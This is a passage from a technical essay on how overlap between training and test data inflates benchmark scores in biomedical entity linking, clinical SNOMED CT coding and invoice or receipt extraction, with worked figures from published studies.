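A lookup table could answer up to 80% of test A and 10% of test B, yet the Jaccard index is the same for both because it counts each name once, however often it occurs. Its denominator also includes training names absent from the test, so a large training set lowers the index without adding any unseen names to the test. Even if all six test names were in the training set, the index would be only 6/20, or 30%.

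The same thing happens in NCBI-Disease. *Effective Use of Bidirectional Language Modeling for Transfer Learning* (2017) counts 1,902 distinct disease names in the corpus's training and development sets and 423 in its test set, of which 232 are unseen. That leaves 191 names in both, so the Jaccard index is 191/2,134, or 9.0%, the same as in the audit. But those 191 names are 45% of the distinct test names, and common names are more likely to be among them. Kim and Kang report that 62.4% of all test mentions are seen.

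The gap is wider for identifiers. Tutubalina, Kadurin and Miftahutdinov (2020), in *Fair Evaluation in Concept Normalization*, found 668 concepts in the NCBI-Disease training set and 203 in the test set, with 136 in both. Those 136 are 67% of the test concepts, although the Jaccard index is 18.5%. By Kim and Kang's counts, 82.8% of test mentions refer to a concept that appears in the training set.

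A high Jaccard index is still informative because it sets a lower bound on the share of distinct test items that also appear in the training set. This holds because the union of the two sets is at least as large as the test set. In CellLink, at least 40.6% of the distinct test concepts must therefore appear in the training set. A low index gives only a weak lower bound, so JNLPBA's 6.6% is compatible with a much larger share of seen mentions.

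### How often a stored answer is right

As with ACE05, seen mentions help a lookup table only if the stored answer is still correct. Leaman and colleagues measured this with what they call ambiguity, the average number of different labels annotators gave the same string. A label here is an entity type plus a concept identifier.

| Corpus | Labels per string |
|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 1.01 |
| BC5CDR | 1.02 |
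| CRAFT | 1.02 |
| NLM-Chem | 1.02 |
| CellLink | 1.07 |
| BioID | 1.35 |

An average of 1.01 means that at most about 1% of the strings have more than one label, since each such string adds at least one extra. So in five of the six corpora, a table that contains a string nearly always has the right concept for it. The exception is BioID, whose annotators used a dozen vocabularies, including separate ones for genes and proteins, so the same string can more easily have several correct answers.

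This average also counts each string once, which can hide ambiguity in names that occur often. *An analysis of entity normalization evaluation biases in specialized domains* (Ferré and Langlais, 2023) instead measures the share of mentions whose string is linked to more than one concept in the corpus. That share is 4.6% in NCBI-Disease, which is small but several times the share of distinct strings that are ambiguous. It is 19.3% in BB4, a corpus about the habitats of bacteria. Some of this ambiguity may come from annotation errors or vague guidelines, as Leaman and colleagues note about their own figures.

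Low ambiguity makes a lookup table reliable for entity linking, where the mentions are already marked. A table can still be unreliable for finding mentions, because the ambiguity measure leaves out cases where a string appears in the text but the annotators didn't mark it, or marked a longer name that contains it. When Kim and Kang marked mentions in NCBI-Disease using a dictionary built from the training set, only 52.7% of the marked spans were correct.

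For linking, the best predictor of the score a lookup table can reach is the share of test mentions whose string occurs in the training set with the same answer. Ferré and Langlais call this share redundancy, and it is 63.3% in NCBI-Disease and 24.6% in BB4. A table of exact strings can't score higher than this, and it scores lower only when a string has several answers and the table has stored the wrong one. *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (2020) also combines string overlap and label agreement in its entity coverage ratio, which is highest when a test entity has occurred in training only with its correct label.

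How far the repeats raise a model's score also depends on how much worse it does without them. Rearranging the formula for overall accuracy gives:

**overall accuracy − accuracy on unseen items = s × (accuracy on seen items − accuracy on unseen items),**

where s is the share of seen mentions. A benchmark's builders can calculate s from the annotations alone. The difference in brackets requires running a model.

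### What happened when researchers removed the repeats

Tutubalina and colleagues tested six entity-linking datasets for overlap between training and test data. They removed every test mention whose string also occurred in the training or development set, and kept only one copy of each remaining name. Together, these steps removed about 80% of the test mentions.

They compared BioSyn, then the state of the art, with a baseline. BioSyn learns from the training labels to rank the names in a terminology by their similarity to a mention. The baseline uses BioBERT without further training and picks the name whose embedding is closest to the mention's. The results are dated, since both systems are from 2020 and use a small BERT model. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

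| Test set | Mentions kept | BioSyn, all | BioSyn, refined | BioBERT, all | BioBERT, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 204 of 960 | 90.7 | 72.5 | 83.9 | 47.5 |
| BC5CDR diseases | 657 of 4,424 | 93.5 | 74.1 | 91.3 | 65.1 |
| BC5CDR chemicals | 425 of 5,385 | 96.3 | 83.8 | 94.7 | 79.3 |
| BC2GN (genes) | 985 of 2,987 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| TAC 2017 (side effects on drug labels) | 1,544 of 6,343 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 87.8 | 54.7 |
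| SMM4H 2017 (side effects in tweets) | 831 of 2,500 | 83.8 | 60.5 | 33.9 | 14.3 |
| **Average** | | **91.8** | **76.7** | **77.7** | **54.9** |

BioSyn lost 15 points on average. The share of mentions removed doesn't fully explain the loss. BC2GN and SMM4H each lost two thirds of their mentions, but BioSyn dropped 5.0 points on the genes and 23.3 on the tweets. It handled new gene names nearly as well as repeated ones, whereas patients on Twitter often describe side effects in words far from the official terms. The largest share of mentions, 92%, was removed from the chemicals, but BioSyn dropped only 12.5 points on them.

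Accuracy on the removed mentions also follows from the published figures. On NCBI-Disease, BioSyn got about 871 of 960 mentions right, including about 148 of the 204 in the refined set. It was therefore right on about 723 of the other 756, or 95.6%. The same calculation gives 93.7% for the BioBERT baseline. The two systems were about two points apart on the repeats and 25 points apart on the rest. Because the repeats outnumber the other mentions by almost four to one, the difference on the full test set was 6.8 points.

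BioSyn's 15-point loss does not measure how much it had memorised, because the BioBERT baseline, which had no training on the labels, lost even more, 22.8 points on average. A more likely explanation is that the remaining names are harder. Names that recur tend to be common and standard, and a terminology usually lists them as written. Tutubalina and colleagues describe adding the training mentions to the dictionary that a system searches, which could have given the baseline stored answers. But a system with those entries should find nearly every repeated name, and the baseline was right on only about 44% of the mentions removed from the tweets.

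Later results on hospital and clinical text make this clearer. *Medical Crossing* (Alekseev, Miftahutdinov and colleagues, 2022) removed test mentions seen in training but kept repeats within the test set. It tested SapBERT, a model pretrained on medical synonyms, before and after fine-tuning on each benchmark's training set.

| Accuracy | All mentions | Unseen mentions |
|---|---|---|
| **CANTEMIST** (Spanish, tumours) | | |
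| Before fine-tuning | 57.5% | 28.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| **CodiEsp** (Spanish, diagnoses) | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 47.8% | 32.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 67.2% | 47.6% |
| **MCN** (English, hospital notes) | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 66.3% | 62.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 69.4% | 66.9% |

On CANTEMIST, the model scored 29 points lower on unseen mentions before it had trained on any of the benchmark's labels, so those mentions are more difficult. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 22 points overall and by 25 points on unseen mentions. If the model had only stored the training answers, the gain would have been limited to seen mentions. On CodiEsp, the gain on unseen mentions was somewhat smaller than the overall gain (15 points against 19), and on MCN it was slightly larger.

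Alekseev and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which removed names nearly the same as a training name, such as "depressed" where the training set has "depression". This lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by only another two to three points, so small spelling variations don't account for much of its success on new names.

As in NER, a model can succeed on new names without using the rest of the sentence. Ferré and Langlais note that the entity-linking methods of the time generally used only the mention itself. If such a system scores higher on unseen mentions, it is better at recognising that two names refer to the same thing. Testing its use of context would require a benchmark with more strings whose meaning depends on the sentence, and most of these corpora have few.

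### Redundancy and new concepts across two corpora

Ferré and Langlais compared whole datasets instead of filtering one. They report redundancy and a zero-shot indicator, the share of distinct test concepts that never occur in training. They ran BioSyn, C-Norm (which had led on BB4) and a simple baseline of their own. The baseline looks up each mention among the terminology's names and the training mentions, and uses word representations to choose an answer only when the lookup fails.

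| | NCBI-Disease | BB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 63.3% | 24.6% |
| Concepts absent from training | 27.3% | 48.2% |
| Ambiguous mentions | 4.6% | 19.3% |
| BioSyn accuracy | 89.6% | 59.1% |
| C-Norm accuracy | 73.8% | 64.8% |
| Baseline accuracy | 78.7% | 55.4% |

BioSyn beats C-Norm by almost 16 points on NCBI-Disease, the more repetitive corpus, and trails it by almost six on BB4. The baseline, which is largely a lookup table, also beats C-Norm on NCBI-Disease and loses to it on BB4. These results fit the idea that redundancy favours systems that match strings, but other differences could also affect the scores. BioSyn's text-cleaning steps add 8.3 points on NCBI-Disease and 2.5 on BB4. C-Norm's word representations were tuned for BB4, and memory limits meant that only a reduced version of it could be run on NCBI-Disease. Many BB4 mentions also need two or more concepts, which lowers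 the score of any system that returns only one.

In a further experiment, the researchers cut BioSyn's list of possible answers for NCBI-Disease from 9,664 concepts to the 695 in the training and development sets, and its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.2%. A shorter list can only make it easier to match mentions whose correct concepts are still on it, so at least 10.4 points of the original score came from concepts in neither set. On BB4, the minimum was 16.5 points. BioSyn could identify these concepts because it compares each mention with the names in the terminology, which include names for concepts the annotators never used.

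Newer systems depend less on the training labels. *Training-Free BioNEL-RAG* (2026) retrieves candidates from a terminology and has an LLM choose among them, without using the benchmark's training set. On NCBI-Disease, it is 0.7 points more accurate than a fine-tuned combination of SapBERT and BioSyn. The system can't have achieved that score by learning mappings from the training set that recur in the test set. Contamination could still explain the score, because NCBI-Disease has been public for more than a decade and the LLM may have seen it in pretraining.

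### Whether a test without repeats is realistic

One objection to removing repeats is that real documents, such as a hospital department's notes, contain many of them. A test in which every name is new and appears once gives a rare syndrome the same weight as a common disease. *CoSiNES* (2023) used the refined test sets of Tutubalina and colleagues to avoid the overlap, but scores on those sets predict performance on ordinary documents no better than scores on the full sets do. Removing repeats also makes the test sets smaller and their scores less precise. With 204 mentions left in NCBI-Disease, an accuracy of 72.5% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

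Removing repeats can also distort a test in other ways. In Custom CADEC, a re-divided set of patients' forum posts, no mention string appears in both training and test. But its builders also removed ambiguous mentions, and only 181 of the 1,036 concepts in the previous version remain. Every concept in its test sets occurs in training, and Ferré and Langlais observe that such a benchmark cannot test whether a system can handle a concept it has never seen.

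The objection is weaker as a defence of the original test sets, because their share of repeats isn't typical of other text either. Training and test documents in a benchmark usually come from the same narrow source. *We are not ready yet* reports that the NCBI-Disease training set shares 70% of concepts with its own test set but 32% with the disease part of the BC5CDR test set. For the BC5CDR training set, the figures are 60% with its own test set and 24% with that of NCBI-Disease. Both corpora consist of PubMed abstracts about diseases, but NCBI-Disease comes largely from genetics and BC5CDR from research on drug side effects. Leaman and colleagues found that disorders caused by chemicals make up 5.8% of the disease annotations in BC5CDR and 0.05% of those in NCBI-Disease, and that 90.8% of the NCBI-Disease articles date from before 2000.

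A broader sample contains many new concepts even without filtering. *MedMentions* (2019) contains 4,392 abstracts selected at random from about a year of PubMed and randomly divided into training, development and test sets. About 42% of the distinct test concepts don't occur in the training set. Common concepts will still make up a larger share of the mentions than of the distinct concepts, so this figure doesn't imply that a deployed system would process mostly new material.

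Reporting recall separately for each group of mentions lets readers who know how common each group is in their own documents reweight the figures. Kim and Kang kept all the test mentions in NCBI-Disease and gave BioBERT's recall as 95.5% on seen mentions, 80.9% on new names for known concepts and 84.1% on new concepts. If the share of seen mentions were halved to 31.2%, and the two unseen groups stayed in the same proportion to each other, BioBERT's recall would fall from 90.5% to about 86.5%. The recall of the training-set dictionary would halve to 27.7%.

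## Clinical coding: the competition a dictionary won

Hospital notes are harder to code than PubMed abstracts, because doctors write in shorthand and the list of possible answers is much longer. In the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge, which ran from December 2023 to March 2024, teams had to find the clinical concepts in discharge notes and give each its SNOMED CT code. The challenge had 553 registered entrants, and a dictionary won, ahead of a system built on BERT and one built on an LLM. *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) compares the three. The organisers and all three winning teams helped write it.

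### The notes and the score

The notes come from MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of about 331,000 de-identified discharge notes from a Boston hospital. Six annotators with clinical backgrounds marked findings, procedures and body structures, three branches of SNOMED CT that together hold about 217,000 concepts.

| | Notes | Annotations | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 204 | 51,572 | 5,336 |
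| Test | 68 | 23,234 | 4,082 |
| Both, as published | 272 | 74,808 | 6,624 |

The training notes cover about 2.5% of the concepts that could be correct answers, and 2,162 of the 5,336 training concepts occur only once. Of the test concepts, 1,288 (32%) never occur in training. These are mostly rare, so they account for only 1,946 (8.4%) of the test annotations.

The score is based on intersection over union (IoU), the Jaccard index between the characters the system linked to a concept and those the annotators linked to it.

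Davidson and colleagues give the example "CT head revealed no internal hemorrhage". The annotators linked "CT head" (seven characters, including the space) to the concept for a CT scan of the head. If that concept occurs nowhere else, its IoU depends on the system's output as follows.

| Output | IoU |
|---|---|
| "CT head", correct concept | 7/7 = 1 |
| "CT", correct concept | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| "CT head revealed", correct concept | 7/16 = 0.438 |
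| "CT head", another concept | 0/7 = 0 |

(The paper prints 2/16 for the third case, which doesn't fit its own definition.) In the last case the other concept's score also falls, because its denominator grows by seven characters.

The dataset's documentation page, *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* (Hardman, Banks and colleagues, 2026), defines the final score as the plain average of the scores for all concepts that occur in the annotators' answers or the system's output. A concept that occurs once therefore counts as much as one that occurs 200 times, and a concept that only the system used counts as a zero in the average.

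A perfect score is unattainable because the annotators disagreed with each other. Davidson and colleagues estimate the average agreement between two annotators at 0.85, ignoring differences in span boundaries, and treat that as the upper limit on scores.

### How the three winning systems worked

**KIRI** was a team of four researchers at the KI Research Institute in Israel. They planned to build an LLM system and wrote a dictionary as a baseline to compare it with, according to Gibboni, in *Meet the winners of the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge*. The dictionary soon looked more promising, so they spent their time studying its errors and improving it. It works like this:

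1. Collect the annotated mentions from the training notes, the concept names in SNOMED CT, and synonyms from OMOP, a set of shared medical vocabularies.
2. Add variants by applying simple linguistic rules and reordering the words of longer names.
3. Store each entry as a pair (section header, mention) that points to a concept. Keep one dictionary that distinguishes capital letters and one that doesn't.
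4. Split a new note into sections and mark every string that matches an entry.
5. Where matches overlap, keep the longer mention, and prefer an entry for that section to a general one.
6. Use the relations in SNOMED CT to extend some mentions and make some concepts more specific.

This is slightly more than a strict lookup table, because the same string can have different codes under "Physical exam" and "Laboratory results". The rest of the sentence barely affects the answer.

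*SNOBERT* (Kulyabin, Sokolov and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into two stages. First, a BERT model labels each piece of text as the beginning or continuation of a finding, a procedure or a body structure, or as none of these. SapBERT then compares each labelled span with the names of about 200,000 concepts, and another model reranks the closest matches. The team also built a fixed dictionary of the most common concepts in the training data and matched it against the test notes.

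**MITEL-UNIUD**, a team from the University of Udine, used Mistral 7B, a small open LLM. *A Two-Stage Pipeline for Linking Clinical Notes to SNOMED CT*, by Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea, describes how they fine-tuned two copies to reproduce a passage with tags around the mentions, one reading 100 tokens at a time and the other 500. For each mention, a search index of SNOMED CT names and synonyms returns the ten nearest concepts, and another fine-tuned Mistral picks one based on the surrounding text. A small lexicon built from the training annotations then restores missed mentions and corrects recurring errors.

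All three winners used SNOMED CT's own names and, at some stage, a dictionary built from the training set. Only KIRI used no neural model to find mentions or choose between concepts.

### Scores on seen and unseen concepts

| | KIRI | SNOBERT | MITEL-UNIUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score (average per concept) | 0.4202 | 0.4194 | 0.3777 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.408–0.433 | 0.407–0.432 | 0.366–0.391 |
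| Seen concepts | 0.526 | 0.521 | 0.470 |
| Unseen concepts | 0.270 | 0.235 | 0.231 |
| Average weighted by occurrence | 0.619 | 0.615 | 0.572 |

KIRI, the dictionary system, won the prize, but its official score was not significantly different from that of SNOBERT, the best neural system, so the result does not establish that the dictionary was better. Both scored well above the median entry (0.257) and the organisers' starter system (0.179).

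Surprisingly, KIRI scored 0.270 on unseen concepts, the highest of the three, although a training-set dictionary alone would score zero there. Those points must come from the terminology-dictionary part of KIRI, that is, the SNOMED CT names, the outside synonyms and the rules that expand them.

The two neural systems also searched SNOMED CT's names, so access to the terminology can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that they could link only the spans their first stage found, and that stage had learned to recognise mentions from 204 notes. KIRI marks any string in its dictionary, whether or not an annotator ever marked anything similar.

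Davidson and colleagues analysed the 1,260 concepts on which all three systems scored below 0.1, and their results fit this account. When they pooled the three systems' errors, missed spans made up 43.0% of the characters they counted and links to the wrong concept 41.9%. Over 90% of the missed-span errors came from 263 concepts, only four of which had more than five training examples. But the pooled figures don't show whether KIRI missed fewer spans than the others, and the lead on unseen concepts is only 0.035, with no published confidence interval.

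*SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) describes a later system for the same task and gives more direct evidence for the value of a terminology. Songsiritat trained a BERT model to pick the right concept from ten options, first using only SNOMED CT's names, synonyms and hierarchy, and then using annotated notes.

| Correct concept ranked first | Seen concepts | Unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 26% | 27% |
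| After training on SNOMED CT | 85% | 71% |
| After training on annotated notes | 95% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came before the model had processed any annotated notes. In a separate comparison, the SNOMED CT stage added 0.015 to the final score, almost all of it on unseen concepts. SNOMED CT was also the only source of candidates for those concepts. Searching its names put the right answer in the top ten for 77% of unseen concepts and 97% of seen ones.

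### Averaging per concept or per occurrence

KIRI scores 0.420 when every concept counts equally and 0.619 when each is weighted by how often it occurs. The weighted score is higher because KIRI tends to do better on more frequent concepts. For example, if a test had one concept that occurred 99 times with an IoU of 0.9 and another that occurred once with an IoU of 0, the unweighted average would be 0.45 and the weighted average 0.89.

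In the challenge, concepts absent from the training data have 32% of the weight in the first kind of average and 8.4% in the second, which weights concepts by how often they occur. More than nine tenths of the weight in the second average therefore goes to concepts for which a system could have stored an answer from training.

That shift accounts for less than a third of the rise, however. Combining KIRI's results for seen and unseen concepts by the formula for mixtures gives:

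- per concept: 0.684 × 0.526 + 0.316 × 0.270 = 0.445
- per occurrence: 0.916 × 0.526 + 0.084 × 0.270 = 0.505

The first figure is a little above the official 0.420, probably because the official average also includes zeros for concepts that KIRI output but the annotators never used. The second is 0.11 below the actual 0.619 because scores also differ within the groups. A concept with hundreds of training examples tends to score much better than one with a single example, though both count as "seen". When many concepts are rare, it helps to report scores by the number of training examples as well.

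Per-concept averaging makes the challenge hard for systems that rely on stored answers, but a dictionary still came first. The weighted figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how much of its everyday coding a system would get right. It is a poor measure of performance on rare diagnoses, because a system could miss all 1,946 annotations of unseen concepts and lose at most 0.084.

### What happens to "stable"

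Davidson and colleagues illustrate ambiguous strings with "stable" and four similar phrases, such as "no substantial change". Across the training and test notes, the annotators linked these phrases to five different SNOMED CT concepts, a total of 238 times.

| Concept | Annotations | Mean IoU of the three winners |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition stable | 206 | 0.60 |
| Symptom not changed | 20 | 0.00 |
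| Stable blood pressure | 6 | 0.39 |
| Normal vital signs | 5 | 0.91 |
| Patient condition unchanged | 1 | 0.09 |

A table that always returned "Patient's condition stable" would be right 206 times out of 238 (87%). It would score zero on four of the five concepts, so its average per concept would be about 0.17.

The neural systems made the same mistake. None of the three winners ever coded "Symptom not changed" correctly, although 15 of its 20 mentions were the word "stable". On average, they found 94% of the text marked as "Patient's condition stable", but only 63% of the text they gave that code was correct. A model that falls back on the most common code for each string would produce this pattern.

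The exception is "normal vital signs", which occurs only in the laboratory results, a highly structured part of the note. All three systems did well on it. KIRI's section headers are enough to separate a case like this.

A careful reader may not be able to do much better on the rest. The five concepts are close in meaning, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that different annotators may have preferred different ones. If so, the text contains no clue to the expected answer. Songsiritat found similar habits in decisions about what to mark at all. Annotators marked every occurrence of the abbreviation "pcp" in 32 notes and none in 38 others.

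Noori (2026), in *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context*, used the same notes to test how well a concept can be predicted when its mention was hidden and only the surrounding text, up to 350 characters on either side, was available. A simple method that compares words in the context ranked the right concept first among 5,317 candidates 14.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for always guessing the most common concept. The context helped mainly with familiar concepts. The right answer was in the top ten in 43.9% of cases where the concept occurred in more than ten training notes, but in only 7.7% where it occurred in one or two. A stronger language model would probably extract more from the same text.

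### What the result says about LLMs

The 2024 ranking is weak evidence about LLMs in general. The only LLM among the winners had 7 billion parameters, and its main weakness was finding mentions. In the team's own tests, it reached an F1 of 0.724 at that step, while the linking step chose the right concept for 89.1% of mentions. The LLM added little to the linking, since the search index alone was right 87.0% of the time.

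Davidson and colleagues conclude that the shortage of labelled data limited all three systems more than their design did. They also report that the two neural systems seemed to gain more than the dictionary from each additional training example. The systems' ranking might have been different with a larger training set.

The dictionary still did better than much newer models, but it had training data that they lacked. Born and colleagues retrained KIRI on their re-annotated version of the notes, where it scored 50.5% IoU. The best result from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 14.6%, with retrieval. KIRI could learn from 204 training notes what the annotations include and where the spans begin and end, while the LLMs had no training notes. The gap was smaller on F1, where KIRI scored 77.6%, about 16 points above Opus without retrieval. The experiment shows that an LLM without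 training examples is a poor substitute for a dictionary built from them, but not how the same LLM would do if given the dictionary or the training notes.

### The 2026 benchmark

SNOMED International, in *SNOMED CT Entity Linking AI Benchmark*, announced a permanent successor to the challenge, which opened in March 2026. All 272 original notes are now training data, after a review that changed about 4.5% of the annotations. The new test set has 20 hidden notes with about 5,000 annotations. These were the leading scores on 18 October 2026, along with those of the organisers' two reference systems:

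| System | Average per concept | Weighted by occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-PI | 0.5387 | 0.6629 |
| Second entry | 0.4985 | 0.6423 |
| Third entry | 0.4695 | 0.6273 |
| Fourth entry | 0.4657 | 0.6165 |
| Reference dictionary, based on KIRI's approach | 0.4582 | 0.6234 |
| Reference system with search and the LLM Qwen3 | 0.2321 | 0.2160 |

More than two years after the challenge, KIRI's approach was in fifth place, or fourth when the average is weighted by occurrence. Its score of 0.4582 isn't strictly an improvement on the 0.4202 from 2024, because the test notes are different and there is more training data.

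SNO-PI beats the reference dictionary by 0.08, but it also includes a dictionary. It finds possible mentions by matching text against SNOMED CT names and every span text from the training notes, then adds the spans that a BERT model finds. SapBERT retrieves ten candidates for each mention, and seven models vote to choose one or none.

One of the seven is Qwen3-8B, an LLM that Songsiritat fine-tuned to score the candidates instead of writing out an answer. It was the best of the seven on its own, but adding it to the other six raised the final score only from 0.5352 to 0.5387. The Qwen3 family appears in both the top system and the weakest one in the table, so how a system uses an LLM and what it has learned from the annotated notes evidently matter a great deal.

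The benchmark is unlikely to show how the largest LLMs compare. DrivenData, which hosts it, allows closed models and outside data, but Songsiritat reports that submissions must run offline on a single graphics processor within an hour. That rules out any model available only over the internet.

The leaderboard does not separate seen from unseen concepts. The nearest substitute is Songsiritat's own test, in which the system had 174 training notes, ran without Qwen3 and was scored on the 68 test notes from 2024. It correctly linked 85.8% of the annotated spans for seen concepts and 68.5% for unseen ones. Most failures on unseen concepts happened before the final choice, because the system had not proposed the span or the search had not retrieved the right concept. Concepts with at most two training examples made up 36% of all concepts and accounted for 58% of the gap to a perfect score.

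## Receipts and invoices: when the test documents share layouts with the training documents

KIRI's clinical dictionary stored each mention with the section of the note where it occurs, but on an invoice, position alone can be the key. Suppose a supplier always prints the amount due in the bottom right corner. A system trained on a few of its invoices can store the rule "for this supplier, return the number in the bottom right corner", which gives the right answer on later invoices even though the amount is different each time. This kind of memorising relies on a repeated layout (the arrangement of fields on the page, which some researchers call the template), so a search for strings shared by the training and test data would miss it.

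### How a layout gets into both training and test sets

Extraction from a scan usually begins with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the image into words and records their positions. A model then labels each word with the field it belongs to, such as the date or the total, or marks it as outside every field. Text-only models receive only the words, in reading order. Layout-aware models also receive the words' coordinates, and many receive the image too. A multimodal LLM can skip these steps by taking the page image and a list of fields and writing out the values.

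Each business tends to use the same layout for its documents, and a benchmark often contains several documents from one business. If the builders pick 35% of the documents at random for the test set, and a test receipt comes from a business with two receipts in the collection, there is a 65% chance that the other one is in the training set. For a business with three receipts, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is 88%, and for five it is over 98%.

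SROIE is a collection of about 1,000 scanned receipts from a 2019 competition. Systems must find each receipt's company, address, date and total (*Deep Learning based Visually Rich Document Content Understanding*, 2024). *Improving Information Extraction on Business Documents with Specific Pre-Training Tasks* (2023) notes that most layouts in the test set also occur in the training set.

FUNSD is more varied. *FUNSD* (Jaume, Ekenel and Thiran, 2019) introduced 199 annotated forms, on which systems label pieces of text as headings, questions or answers. According to *Revising FUNSD dataset for key-value detection in document images* (2020), these were sampled at random from 3,200 forms taken from a tobacco-industry archive, and the dataset's builders had already removed duplicate images. But the same blank form filled in by two people gives two different images, so some layouts still repeat.

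### Re-dividing SROIE and FUNSD

In *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* (2023), Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues at the bank BNP Paribas measured the repetition in both datasets, using a different method for each.

Grouping the SROIE receipts by business, and treating each business as having one layout, gives groups of 1 to 76 receipts. On that assumption, 75% of the test receipts have a layout that also occurs in training.

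For FUNSD, they compared the printed questions on each pair of forms:

**overlap = questions on both forms / questions on the longer form.**

If one form has ten questions and another has eight, all of them also on the first, the overlap is 8/10 = 0.8. The researchers sorted some forms by hand and chose 0.7 as the threshold for a shared layout. By this measure, 8 of the 50 test forms (16%) repeated a training layout, and no group had more than four forms.

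They then re-split each dataset so that every group was entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, and fine-tuned 14 models on the old and new splits. Each F1 score is an average over four runs.

| Model | SROIE, original | SROIE, re-divided | Change on SROIE | Change on FUNSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text only** | | | | |
| BERT base | 92.47 | 81.00 | −11.47 | −5.78 |
| BERT large | 93.72 | 81.15 | −12.57 | −5.13 |
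| ALBERT base | 92.28 | 79.86 | −12.42 | −3.73 |
| ALBERT large | 88.96 | 82.82 | −6.14 | −3.88 |
| RoBERTa base | 93.90 | 86.05 | −7.85 | −1.93 |
| RoBERTa large | 94.99 | 87.86 | −7.13 | −2.15 |
| **Layout-aware** | | | | |
| LayoutLM base | 94.57 | 84.80 | −9.77 | −0.19 |
| LayoutLM large | 94.70 | 84.78 | −9.92 | +1.66 |
| LiLT base | 95.41 | 89.38 | −6.03 | −2.65 |
| LayoutLMv2 base | 96.14 | 87.92 | −8.22 | +0.47 |
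| LayoutLMv2 large | 96.55 | 87.98 | −8.57 | +1.35 |
| LayoutXLM base | 94.75 | 87.99 | −6.76 | −0.06 |
| LayoutLMv3 base | 95.11 | 87.86 | −7.25 | +0.26 |
| LayoutLMv3 large | 95.87 | 88.47 | −7.40 | +0.02 |

These scores are now history. The models date from 2018 to 2022, and the largest has 426 million parameters.

On SROIE every model lost at least six points, and the average loss was 8.7. (The paper's conclusion gives averages of 96.38 and 88.78, which don't match its results for the individual models.) RoBERTa base, which gets no coordinates, scored slightly below both sizes of LayoutLM on the original division but above both on the new one.

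Memorised positions can't explain all of the loss. Receipts from one business also carry the same company name and address, so for two of the four fields the training set often contains the answer itself. Re-dividing by business removes the repeated strings and layouts together, and Laatiri and colleagues don't report scores by field. BERT lost more than any layout-aware model, so memorised words probably account for a good part of the loss. A smaller version of SROIE called Payment-Receipts comes closer to isolating the effect of layout. It keeps at most five receipts per layout and scores only the date and the total, which change from one receipt to the next.

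FUNSD had much less repetition to remove, and five of the eight layout-aware models scored slightly higher after the re-division. The three text-only base models lost 3.8 points on average. By the mixture formula, eight repeated forms out of 50 could explain that loss only if the models scored about 24 points higher on them than on the other forms. This is possible, but the new division also has different test forms, which may be harder for a model without coordinates.

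### DocILE's three layout groups

A benchmark can also keep the repeated layouts and label them. *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) did this for 6,680 invoices, orders and similar documents. A clustering program grouped documents whose fields had similar horizontal positions and whose sender details and table headings matched. It ignored vertical position, because a longer table pushes everything below it down the page. The researchers then corrected the groups by hand and found 1,152 layouts.

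The 1,000 test documents were sorted by how many available training documents had the same layout. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on DocILE. "Fields" are single items such as the invoice number, and "line items" are the entries in the table of goods or services.

| | No training documents | 1 to 3 | 4 or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test documents | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
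| Fields | 52.4 | 62.0 | 74.2 | 66.4 |
| Line items | 59.8 | 56.8 | 75.6 | 68.6 |

The model scored almost 22 points higher on fields in layouts with at least four training documents than on fields in unseen layouts. The documents come from two archives, one of industry papers and one of broadcasters' files on political advertising. The researchers used the same proportions of the three layout groups for each archive, so a difference between the archives can't explain the gap. Common layouts may still be easier to read than rare ones.

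For line items, having one to three training documents with the same layout didn't help. *Extended Overview of DocILE 2023* (Šimsa, Uřičář and colleagues, 2023) reports the same surprising pattern among the entries to a competition on this data. For fields, most entries scored roughly 10% higher with one to three such documents than with none. One entry, based on the image-recognition model YOLOv8, had the best overall F1 on fields but did much worse on unseen layouts. The organisers suggest that it was more prone to overfitting because the team hadn't used DocILE's 932,000 unlabelled documents.

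The overall score of 66.4 depends on the organisers' choice to use unseen layouts for a quarter of the test documents. A reader can use the group scores to estimate the result for another mix. If 90% of a company's documents had well-known layouts and 10% had unseen ones, the model's F1 on fields would be about 72, and with an even mix it would be about 63. These figures are approximate because F1 doesn't average exactly across groups.

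### Multimodal LLMs on familiar and unfamiliar layouts

In the available results for LLMs without fine-tuning, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar layouts almost disappears. *Problem Solved?* (Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst, 2025) used registration forms from *VRDU* (2022), a benchmark that tests the two separately. The training and test documents share one layout in the familiar-layout test and have none in common in the unfamiliar-layout test.

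| F1 | Same layout as training | Unseen layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Not fine-tuned** | | |
| GPT-4o, page images | 0.902 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5, page images | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 0.798 | 0.788 |
| **Fine-tuned** | | |
| ERNIE-Layout | 0.663 | 0.397 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 0.603 | 0.194 |

The LLMs had not trained on the benchmark's documents, so the column headings describe only what the fine-tuned models had seen. As expected, the LLMs did equally well in both columns. This suggests that the documents in the second test are not much harder in themselves, and that the large drops for LayoutLMv3 and ERNIE-Layout probably come from their training. However, both models scored poorly even on the familiar layout, and a better fine-tuning run might narrow the gap. It's also possible that the LLMs had seen these public forms in pretraining.

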